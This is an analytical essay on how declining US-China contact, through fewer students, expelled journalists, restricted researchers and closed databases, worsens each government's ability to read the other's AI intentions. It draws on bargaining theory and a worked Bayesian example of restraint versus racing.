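# Misreading Intentions Between AI Powers: How Reduced Contact Raises the Risk of Miscalculation

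## What does it mean to read a rival's intentions?

Reading a rival's intentions means judging what another government plans to do with its weapons, money and technology, or what it would choose to do with them if circumstances changed. This differs from estimating its capability, which is what it is able to do. Outsiders can often count ships, missiles and factories because they cost money and take up space. But a plan may exist only in the heads of a few officials, and a government may not know how it would act in a future crisis.

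The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 began when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The photographs showed Soviet capability but not intent. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, drawing on military scholars, treats "how far the Soviet Union was willing to go" as President Kennedy's central question. Kennedy had to choose among an air strike, a blockade and a bargain, and he could not have predicted Moscow's response to any of them from a more exact count of the missiles. An accurate count of weapons still mattered, because an invasion might have run into tactical nuclear warheads that American planners did not know had already reached the island.

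The United States and China now face a similar problem over artificial intelligence (AI). Each can roughly estimate how many chips and data centres the other has, but has much less evidence of how the other intends to use them.

### The view from above

Companies train and run AI models on chips housed in large data centres. One of China's largest is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and belongs to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated its computing power mainly from satellite photographs of its roofs. Computers turn electricity into heat, so the researchers counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat those units could remove, and inferred that the machines inside could draw 286 megawatts across four buildings. They left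 out a group of nearly identical buildings on the same campus because these had too few cooling towers to suit powerful AI chips.

They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate the likely mix of chips in the three buildings already operating. That mix would provide computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

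Cottier and Bye had to turn from photographs to documents to judge what the campus was used for. Huawei's material describes servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye thought it likely that many different customers share the site. Even an exact estimate of computing power would not show its purpose. A campus of that size could run a shopping assistant, analyse radar data for the Chinese navy, or train models as part of a bid for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The cooling towers would look the same in each case, and the same machines could switch from one job to another overnight.

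Satellite images are useful for catching careless claims about what has been built. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares the builder Khazna's announcements with images of its site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna said in October 2024 that the centre would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The images showed construction well behind that schedule, and the company later gave December 2026 for the first phase. But ordinary satellite images show only the outside of a building, not the chips or racks inside. They are also better suited to tracking construction than operation, because little changes outwardly once the builders leave, and the decisions that matter most for judging intentions are made after that.

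Even the counting is less exact than Horinger suggests. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells such data, and their own count of more than 1,000 facilities comes to over 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States by the end of 2026. This uncertainty makes intentions harder to judge, because governments guess a programme's purpose partly from its size.

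### When the reading is wrong

A misperception is a false belief about another government's intentions, capabilities or likely reactions. A government may be too fearful and mistake a peaceful programme for a hostile one, or too trusting and miss preparations for an attack. A miscalculation is a decision that turns out badly because it rested on a misperception. A leader who understands a rival correctly but takes a gamble and loses has not miscalculated in this sense.

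Suppose officials in Washington conclude that a new Chinese campus designs weapons, when it actually runs payment software. Their belief is a misperception. If they respond by skipping safety tests to rush an American military system into service, and the system fails, they have miscalculated.

Relations can also worsen without any false belief. In a security dilemma, a term the political theorist John Herz coined in 1950, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A state that cannot tell whether its neighbour is arming for defence or for attack has reason to prepare for an attack, and the neighbour, equally unsure about those preparations, has reason to do the same.

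In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing applies Herz's idea to AI. Xiao writes that American officials increasingly treat China's AI development as a challenge to their whole system, while many in China see the American-led framework of rules and alliances as a means of holding their country back. Xiao adds that AI itself adds to the suspicion, because it is so complex, opaque and fast-changing that intentions are hard to verify.

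### Where knowledge of intentions comes from

Spies and intercepts give the most direct evidence of a rival's plans. An agent inside a ministry can hand over a document, and a tapped telephone can catch officials talking among themselves. But either source may reflect only one faction's view, and the rival may plant false material. Diplomats posted to the capital report what officials tell them in private and who is gaining or losing influence. Analysts at home read open publications such as laws, budgets, speeches, technical papers, company accounts and job advertisements.

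Much of the remaining evidence comes from people whose main work is not assessing a rival's intentions. Journalists interview citizens who would never talk to a foreign embassy. Scholars who meet at conferences learn which problems their colleagues take seriously and which they mention only in grant applications. Businesspeople notice what customers order and which projects officials are pushing. Official talks let a government ask about intentions directly and follow up when the answer is vague. None of these sources is proof, so analysts compare them, and their confidence depends heavily on whether independent sources agree.

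Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In track one talks, officials meet officials and can commit their governments. Track two talks include only private experts, such as academics and retired officers, who can try out ideas that no government has approved. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. For AI, some proposals add a lab-to-lab channel, in which technical staff at laboratories (usually companies that develop AI models) in rival countries communicate directly, with or without government sponsorship.

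Xiao recalls that during the early surge of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, American and Chinese researchers regularly attended the same leading conferences, where they discussed algorithms, safety and ethics. In Xiao's account, some early shared principles grew out of these meetings, including that people should keep meaningful control over AI. Xiao also says that Western security officials tend to think rules and openness can build trust step by step, whereas Chinese officials more often want trust before cooperating on a sensitive technology. This is a broad generalisation, but it would help explain why an American offer of talks might look to Beijing like a request for information.

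Decoupling is the deliberate or gradual cutting of ties between two countries in trade, technology, research, travel and official contact. American export controls on advanced chips are a deliberate case, and a slow decline in student exchanges would be a gradual one. Each of these ties also carries information. Managers visit the other country's offices and factories for trade, and engineers from both countries work on the same problems when they share technology. Scholars with research ties hear about work before it is published. Journalists and students need visas, and diplomats need officials at the other ministry who will meet them. Satellite surveillance doesn't depend on these ties. Spying can continue too, although agents have less cover in a city that few foreigners visit.

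### Why the United States and China

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, but the American share is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

American and Chinese models are much closer in capability than the two countries' stocks of chips are in size. The best comparisons cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading Chinese laboratories publish many of their models in this form, while the leading American ones mostly keep theirs closed. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that a publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days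 earlier on an index that combines many tests. By 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368, against 337 for Kimi.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, the field that most directly interests armed forces and spies. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry finds that the top open-weight model in this field in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap through most of 2025 at six to ten months. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again since the summer.

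All of these numbers describe publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A defence ministry would most like to know about those private models, and for that it needs some view of what goes on inside the other country's laboratories. A gap of three months also doesn't show why China's laboratories are keeping pace. They might want to sell their products, avoid dependence on American suppliers, or overtake the United States and stay ahead.

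### Why intent is harder to see in AI

A rival's intentions for AI are hard to read mainly because a cluster of AI chips can serve many purposes, whereas a missile silo has only one. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology shapes arms control, sorts technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy both use them. When the uses look alike, states need more intelligence to detect a violation. AI is difficult on both counts. A bank and an air force use the same chips and often the same models, and an inspector checking on military work would also see many commercial secrets.

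Observers can therefore describe the same buildings very differently. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report by an intelligence vendor and an American think tank, calls the Chinese build-out "not a market trend" but a state-driven campaign for lasting advantage, with the Chinese military as a central beneficiary. Everlyn and colleagues treat the build-out as a market, with landlords and tenants, and mention that ByteDance's chatbot has 345 million monthly users. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a state can want military advantage from an industry that also has hundreds of millions of users. Reading the state's intentions means judging which purpose would win if the two conflicted, and observers cannot settle that by looking at the buildings.

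Private companies build much of the AI, which makes a state's intentions harder to read. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that these companies' motives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. When a company releases a powerful model, a foreign government has to judge whether the release was a business decision, a state policy, or a business decision that the state allowed for its own reasons. It also has to guess how far the state could redirect the company in an emergency. CSET warns that the risks of miscalculation and unintended escalation will grow as governments and companies compete to deploy more capable systems.

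Finally, much of AI development is software work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) asked how states could check whether others were keeping to agreed rules on large AI projects. In their analysis, much of this checking consists of identifying which models, data and code a developer used. These are files, and they are what a developer most wants to protect from theft. Their scheme uses satellite images and open sources only to supplement six stronger methods: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

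The hardware-based methods still need a good deal of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that until it is done, a state could probably get around them. The methods that rely on people could begin with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against loyal staff who lie. For the next few years, then, each government will probably learn about the inside of the other's laboratories from people or by stealing information.

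Even a perfect check of this kind would show only what a laboratory has done so far. Engineers can copy a model in minutes and adapt it to a new purpose far faster than a shipyard can convert a ferry into a warship. A truthful answer about how a model is used today may be out of date next month, so a rival has to judge both the system and the people who will decide what to do with it next.

Those who worry about decoupling claim that less contact makes governments worse at reading each other's intentions, and that misreading them raises the risk of war or reckless AI development. Either claim could be wrong. Contact might mislead a government or expose its secrets without improving its judgement, and a government that knows how little it can see might act more cautiously.

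## Why can't governments simply tell each other what they intend?

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) recalls that British officials often discussed asking Hitler directly what he wanted, and that the United States did ask Stalin shortly after the Second World War. Jervis adds that people would have thought the idea naive if a professor had proposed it.

A government with peaceful plans will say they are peaceful, but so will a government that is preparing an attack and wants its victim to relax. Since both give the same answer, the government that asked learns nothing. Political scientists call such statements "cheap talk" because they require no sacrifice from the speaker, so a dishonest speaker can make them as easily as an honest one.

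### Bargaining with private information

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever the fighting would have settled. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

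In general, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that state A would win, and let *a* and *b* be the damage war would do to A and its opponent B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share of the prize lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* (between 0.3 and 0.7 in the example). Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists whenever war does any damage, provided that the two sides can divide the prize and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake.

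Leaders can still miss a peaceful deal because each knows things that the other doesn't. If both feel sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 will satisfy both. Even if they agree about who would win, A may not know how willing B is to fight. A larger demand then gets A more if B gives way, but makes war more likely. Fearon shows that A's best demand usually carries some risk of war, unless war would be very costly for A.

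Fearon extends the model by letting B announce, before A chooses its demand, how much it would concede before fighting. The announcement carries no penalty, even if it is false. If A asked for less whenever B sounded tough, every B would sound tough, including those that would never fight, so A would stop believing the announcement. Once both sides have adjusted to each other, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as without the announcement, provided A doesn't pick its demands at random. Fearon concludes that ignorance alone cannot explain a war between rational governments, and that the explanation must also include whatever stops them from sharing what they know.

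Fearon finds an example of this in July 1914, when Germany was secretly backing Austria's plan to crush Serbia. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because asking would have exposed Germany's support for Austria and made Germany look like the aggressor. He also pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. Partly as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder. Jervis doubts these misjudgements were decisive, and thinks Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had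 known it would face Britain, France and Russia together. The episode is therefore better evidence that governments discount each other's statements than that believable statements would have prevented war.

Fearon notes work in economics in which talk alone credibly shows that someone is willing to negotiate seriously, and allows that governments which deal with each other repeatedly may build a reputation worth protecting. Otherwise a government needs a costly signal, a statement or act whose consequences make it less attractive to a sender who does not mean it. CSET lists heavy investment in facilities for testing AI models as a possible example. In a crisis, the most convincing signals tend to be dangerous. Mobilising an army shows that a government is willing to fight because it makes a fight more likely, so a government may knowingly raise the risk of war to be believed.

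### Looking tough and looking harmless

The governments in Fearon's model mostly want to seem tougher than they are. A government building powerful AI may have more reason to seem harmless, at least until it has finished. Yoder (2026) distinguishes these situations in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. In coercive bargaining, a state exaggerates how badly it wants something to get more of it. In reassurance, it tries to convince a rival that their goals are compatible, so that the rival won't act against it.

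A state can have reason to bluff and to hide its ambitions at the same time. In Yoder's example, the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the wider economic order. A Chinese diplomat may therefore have a motive to overstate China's resolve on Taiwan and understate its ambitions elsewhere, perhaps in the same meeting. An American diplomat could have similar motives, and neither can correct for the other's bias by assuming they always overstate or always understate.

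Jervis describes two models of how misjudged intentions lead to war. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, perhaps because it mistook their offers of compromise for weakness. In the spiral model, two states that could settle their differences each exaggerate the other's hostility, and the threats each makes to prevent a war convince the other that its fears were justified. Jervis also names the models after the Second and First World Wars, respectively, but warns that neither war fits its model closely.

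The models imply opposite policies, since the firmness that stops an aggressor will alarm a state that is arming out of fear. Richard Perle, a Senate aide in the 1970s and later an assistant secretary of defence, described the argument that the United States should build up its arms if Soviet intentions were in doubt, because it would need them if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted some money if they weren't. But if the Soviets were arming out of fear, the build-up could also have led them to arm further.

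Jervis points out that disputes over the two models are mostly disputes about a particular rival's intentions. Growing hostility doesn't show which model applies. Relations between Japan and the United States worsened through the 1930s much as the spiral model would predict, but in Jervis's view the threats revealed a real conflict over China on which neither side would yield. When a rival's intentions remain in doubt, Jervis recommends policies that combine firmness with reassurance and would not fail disastrously if the guess were wrong. Jervis concedes that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

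### How much trust is enough?

A government rarely has to be certain of a rival's intentions before it acts. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose model of the security dilemma Yoder and Haynes (2020) call canonical, defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A government will cooperate once that belief is strong enough. Kydd uses this to show that a tragic spiral, in which two peaceful states end up as enemies, can happen even when each side draws sensible conclusions from ambiguous evidence. But he expects most spirals not to be tragic in this sense.

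How much trust is enough depends on what each outcome is worth. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) borrows a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but any hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. Similarly, two governments might both prefer that neither rush untested military AI systems into service, while each fears being the only one to hold back.

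Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing against a restrained rival at 3, mutual racing at 2, and restraining alone at 0. These numbers are illustrative, but their order is that of the stag hunt. If the rival restrains with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*q* is at least 2 + *q*, so *q* must be at least 2/3.

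Now suppose that an aggressive rival always races and a defensive one always restrains. The government should then restrain as long as it puts the chance that the rival is aggressive at no more than 1/3. If a defensive rival might also race out of fear, the government would need to be more confident that the rival is defensive before restraining. Its initial estimate that the rival is aggressive is 30%, so restraint is slightly better, worth 2.8 compared with 2.7 for racing.

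Satellites then spot a large build-up of data centres. An aggressive rival would build them with 90% probability, but a defensive one might well want them too, with 70% probability. Bayes' rule gives the revised chance that the rival is aggressive. It takes the probability that the rival is aggressive and builds, and divides it by the total probability of a build-up:

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 36%

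This is weak evidence, since most defensive rivals would have built the same thing. But it raises the estimate above 1/3, which makes racing the better choice.

Suppose next that the government has a candid channel to the other side, such as scientists who know the programme well and find it hard to hide its purpose. The channel reports "defensive" 80% of the time if the rival is defensive, and 20% of the time if it is aggressive. When such a report arrives, the government applies the same rule to its new estimate, using 0.355 for the unrounded 36%:

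(0.2 × 0.355) ÷ (0.2 × 0.355 + 0.8 × 0.645) ≈ 12%

Restraint is now clearly better. But if the rival can manipulate the channel, by choosing who attends and what they may say, an aggressive rival might get a "defensive" report through 75% of the time:

(0.75 × 0.355) ÷ (0.75 × 0.355 + 0.8 × 0.645) ≈ 34%

| What the government knows | Chance that the rival is aggressive | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
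|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 30% | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| Build-up seen | 36% | 2.58 | 2.64 |
| Build-up, then "defensive" from a candid channel | 12% | 3.52 | 2.88 |
| Build-up, then "defensive" from a manipulated channel | 34% | 2.64 | 2.66 |

A defensive rival gets its message through equally often in both channels, so they differ only in how often an aggressive rival can send the same message. If an aggressive rival, too, could send it 80% of the time, the message would not change the estimate, however many meetings took place and however friendly they were. A channel matters only if an aggressive rival would find it harder to use than a defensive rival would. Yoder argues that, in general, a credible signal has to burden a dishonest sender but need not burden an honest one.

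A candid channel can also increase suspicion. If it had reported "aggressive" after the build-up, the estimate would have risen to about 69%. Better contact makes a government's beliefs more accurate, but this improves relations only if the rival is peaceful.

The calculation assumes that the two observations are independent given the rival's type, so an aggressive rival is equally able to deceive through the channel whether or not it builds openly. But a government planning a large build-up might also prepare its scientists to explain it away, which would make their reassurance weaker evidence. People also don't revise their beliefs as neatly as the calculation implies. Survey experiments on the Iran nuclear deal in *Price of Peace* (2020) found that the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds.

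A rival can manipulate even the messages that spies intercept. Jervis cites a historian's view that the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most anti-Russian minister in Disraeli's cabinet. But if the Russians had known that London was reading the telegrams, they could have written them to deceive. Jervis also suggests that Soviet spies with good access to American thinking may have done some good, if they gave Moscow convincing evidence that the United States was acting defensively.

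### Can great powers ever be confident?

Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. A policy brief based on the article, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, applies this argument to the two countries. Even in a democracy, the few people who know the plans for using force against a major rival can lie about them. A state's goals are also hard to establish, and historians with access to the archives still dispute whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Even if outsiders knew a state's goals, they could misjudge its intentions, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals.

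Rosato argues that behaviour is little better than words as evidence of intentions. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, because doing so would leave them exposed. They could buy only defensive weapons, but delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Joining an international institution also proves little, because institutions seldom punish powerful members who break the rules. Rosato concludes that the United States and China will compete intensely if China continues to rise, and that they could say or do little to prevent it.

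In a later book, Rosato looks at pairs of great powers that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. He finds that they mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. Yet Washington and Moscow also signed major arms treaties in those years, so their mistrust evidently did not prevent a good deal of restraint.

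Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), published in the same journal. Glaser and Kydd had both argued earlier that states can ease a security dilemma through actions a greedy state would avoid, such as reducing their arms. Yoder and Haynes describe the wider dispute as one between scholars who think states must assume the worst about each other and scholars who think a peaceful state should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be believed but not too much to risk.

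Much of this disagreement is about how confident a government needs to be in its rival's intentions. Rosato makes a strong case that great powers cannot be sure of each other's intentions, but this does not mean they must always compete. In the worked example, the government restrains even though it believes there is a 30% chance its rival is aggressive. How much doubt it can accept depends mainly on how bad restraining alone would be. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, it could accept a 50% chance of an aggressive rival. If restraining alone were worth −10, it could accept only about 8%, and something close to Rosato's worst-case reasoning would be correct.

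Jervis likewise holds that the fear of being exploited does the most to drive the security dilemma, and that states which can survive being cheated can wait and see. American officials disagreed about whether the United States was in that position when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters warned that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who expect AI to give someone a decisive strategic advantage are in the same position as the supporters, and will demand far more evidence of good intentions than people who expect a lead in AI to be modest or temporary.

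Yoder takes a position between the two camps, arguing that reassurance is possible but systematically harder than showing resolve. One reason is that the acts that would prove good intentions often hurt honest states too. Cutting its forces would leave a peaceful country more exposed to everyone else, so it may refuse, and its refusal looks just like an aggressive country's. Observers may also be unable to tell which of a state's goals an act reflects. A tariff could be a first move against the existing economic order or just a way to protect some factories.

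Shifts in power also make intentions harder to read, because a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whether or not it means to continue. Yoder applies this to American views of China in the early 2000s, when China was mostly working within institutions led by the United States. A China with hostile aims would have done the same, because cooperation let it grow without provoking opposition. Its cooperation was therefore poor evidence of what it would do later. Even if China's leaders had been sincere, they would have had no easy way to show it.

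### Intentions that change after someone reads them

Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, because they change their minds, new people take office, and new opportunities appear. Inspections could warn of such changes but not prevent them. The worked example ignores such changes because it assumes the rival is either always aggressive or always defensive.

Fearon argues that this problem can cause a war even between governments that have nothing to hide. A declining state may fear what a rising rival will do once the rival is stronger. The rising state would promise moderation to avoid a fight while it is weak, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. The declining state may then consider a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger. More honest conversation would not help much, because the two sides may already understand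 each other perfectly.

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think advanced AI gives more reason to worry about type shifts, meaning changes in a state's aims. No official has ever held the power that a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so rivals have no record to go on, and they may suspect that such power would itself make American leaders more aggressive.

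Jervis's partial remedy is to break one large bargain into many small ones. Each side can then check what the other has done before taking the next step, and loses little if the other cheats. This works only while both sides can still respond to each other. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has to judge how that rival will behave once nobody can punish it.

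## How does losing contact lead to misreading?

In the worked example, a candid report from scientists cut the estimated chance that the rival was aggressive from 36% to 12%. A government that has lost contact with its rival may never receive such a report. It may also lack people who know the rival well enough to judge how likely a defensive government would be to build the same data centres, and the whole calculation depends on that judgement.

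Decoupling can be blamed for misreading only if contact has fallen and judgement has got worse as a result. Good figures show a fall in several kinds of contact between the United States and China. The harm to judgement is much harder to show, partly because governments that already distrust each other tend to cut contact. Kennedy and Wang, in *Breaking the Ice*, describe visits that an American and a Chinese scholar made to each other's countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. They argue that relations had begun to deteriorate before the two societies lost touch, but that losing contact made them worse.

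### Fewer interpreters

More than 11,600 Americans earned academic credit in China in the 2018/19 academic year. *Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) reports that only 1,749 did so in 2023/24. *America's China Talent Challenge* (USCET, 2026) says most of those who still go take short undergraduate courses. The US-China Education Trust (USCET), which promotes academic exchange, convened the group that wrote that report.

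David Lampton, the China scholar who chaired the group, first went to China in October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died. In *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026), he recalls factories without safety measures and patients reluctant to take Chinese-made drugs. He thinks such experience gives a visitor a feel for "how people are going to react". Putting a number on how a defensive government would behave, as in the worked example, requires a similar feel.

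Both governments helped reduce the numbers. China refuses visas to some American scholars because of what they study, and its warnings about spies have made some Chinese institutions reluctant to host Americans. The US government suspended the Fulbright programme in China and several other schemes that funded study there. Some American states have restricted dealings with China so tightly that public universities have cancelled study trips and banned orders of Chinese books and datasets.

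Many students also believe that spending time in China would keep them from getting a security clearance, which many government jobs require. USCET documents this belief and the trouble agencies have recruiting people who know China, but not how often time there leads to being denied a clearance. The security concern has some basis, since Chinese intelligence officers have approached American students in China and recruited a few of them.

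The effect on American expertise is still mostly a forecast. USCET expects a critical shortage within a decade, as today's specialists retire without replacements. The number of Americans studying in China peaked in 2012, and someone who was 20 then is only 34 now. A misreading in 2026 would be hard to attribute to students having stayed home in 2021. Outdated knowledge is a more likely problem for today's analysts, because many of them got to know China when it was more open.

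Some Americans go to Taiwan instead, and their numbers there reached a record in 2024/25, according to IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), a summary of the standard annual count. Taiwan is a good place to learn Chinese, but USCET doubts that anyone can fully understand the mainland from outside it.

Far more people have always travelled in the other direction. The number of Chinese students in the United States has now fallen for six years, and undergraduates account for most of the decline, according to 虎嗅网's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), a Chinese article on American science. New visas fell even faster in the summer of 2025, according to 财新网's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026), a report by the Chinese business publication Caixin.

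| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans earning academic credit in China | over 11,600 (2018/19) | 1,749 (2023/24) | −85% | Ng |
| Chinese students in the US | 372,532 (2019/20) | 254,458 (2025/26) | −32% | *Fewer US students are studying in China*; IIE |
| Chinese undergraduates in the US | about 148,000 (2019/20) | 74,594 (2025/26) | −50% | 虎嗅网; IIE |
| Chinese graduate students in the US | about 137,000 (2019/20) | 114,043 (2025/26) | −17% | 虎嗅网; IIE |
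| US student visas issued to Chinese students, May to August | 61,075 (2024) | 40,034 (2025) | −34% | 财新网 |

The American and Chinese figures measure different things, since a Chinese student may stay for a whole degree and an American for a summer. Even so, China clearly has many more people who have lived in the other country. But their knowledge may not reach China's leaders. A student of electrical engineering in Ohio may also never learn how a Senate committee works, so Beijing relies on a small number of scholars who specialise in the United States for that kind of knowledge.

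Some of those scholars have lost access. Perlez (2019) reported in the *New York Times* that as many as 30 Chinese professors, heads of institutes and policy experts had their American visas cancelled or put under review within a year, as part of an FBI effort to keep out academics suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The FBI may have been right about some of them. Losing 30 of them may plausibly have harmed Beijing's understanding of Washington more than losing thousands of undergraduates, though nobody has measured this.

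Both presidents have said they want the numbers to rise. In September 2025 President Trump said he hoped to see more Chinese students in the United States. During a state visit to Washington in autumn 2026, President Xi invited 100,000 young Americans to China over five years. In 2023 he had set a target of 50,000, which Chinese state media say China met early. The new target averages 20,000 visitors a year, well above the number of American students in China before the pandemic. But China's earlier schemes mostly paid for introductory trips of one to three weeks, which USCET does not expect to produce many China specialists soon.

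### Sources that dry up

Interpreters also need source material. In April 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. That July a revised counter-espionage law extended the definition of spying to cover documents and data that bear on China's "national security and interests". That wording is broad enough to worry people whose work involves collecting statistics.

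The rules trouble Chinese scholars as well. *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy, 2024) collects 27 essays from a joint project of Peking University and CSIS, a Washington think tank. One of them, by Dai Xin of Peking University, is about the "chilling effects" of data regulations on the study of China.

Foreign correspondents can sometimes fill gaps in official data, but China has been expelling them too. *AAJA condemns China expulsion of NY Times reporter Vivian Wang* (General, 2026) reports that Beijing expelled Wang in February 2026 because of a newspaper event featuring Taiwan's president, although Wang had no part in the interview.

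These closures are documented, and it is fairly safe to infer that they make analysis worse. If ten analysts lose access to local statistics, archives and interviews, they may all fall back on the same few speeches and policy documents. They will probably still agree, but their agreement will be much weaker evidence that they are right.

Chinese analysts, by contrast, are rarely short of material, because they can watch congressional hearings online and read leaked plans in American newspapers. Their problem is working out which of thousands of conflicting statements will affect policy, and it helps to have someone in Washington who can ask. Chinese correspondents do some of this work. Journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, write confidential reports for officials as well as public news. The reports are useful to Beijing, but they also make the FBI suspicious of the journalists.

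In July 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would cut Chinese journalists' visas to 90 days and other foreign journalists' visas to 240 days. A correspondent who must apply for an extension every three months will find it hard to cultivate sources in Congress. The same rule set fixed limits on students' stays. A federal court blocked the rule nationwide on 14 September, before it took effect, according to 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026), a Chinese report on student numbers. The case continues, and because the report covers only students, it is less clear whether the block applies to journalists.

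### Researchers who stay at home

An AI researcher may learn more over dinner at a conference than an intelligence analyst can from a month of satellite images, because researchers know which results are hard to get and notice when a colleague stops talking about a subject.

China now seems to be keeping some of its best researchers at home. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. In September Bloomberg reported that some of these employees' spouses and children needed approval too. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises that report and notes that the measures are not a blanket ban.

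Under published rules, China has been able since 15 September 2026 to stop citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator says the rules do not affect ordinary travellers. Investment rules that took effect on 1 July also limit companies' ability to send technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

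American policy keeps out other Chinese researchers. A 2020 presidential proclamation restricts student and exchange visas for people who have studied or worked at institutions that support China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian and military research share technology. 虎嗅网 reports that the United States has since refused visas to applicants from several technical universities, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. These applicants are among the people who would know most about the overlap between China's civilian and military research.

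Official support for joint science has narrowed as well. In 1979, after the United States and China established diplomatic relations, the first agreement President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed was on cooperation in science and technology. The two governments renewed it for five years in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

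Joint work on AI papers continued for longer than official cooperation. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* counted about four times as many papers with both American and Chinese authors in 2021 as in 2010. The two countries had more joint papers than any other pair, but the number grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate in that period. A joint paper can appear long after its authors last met, so these counts are slow to show a loss of contact.

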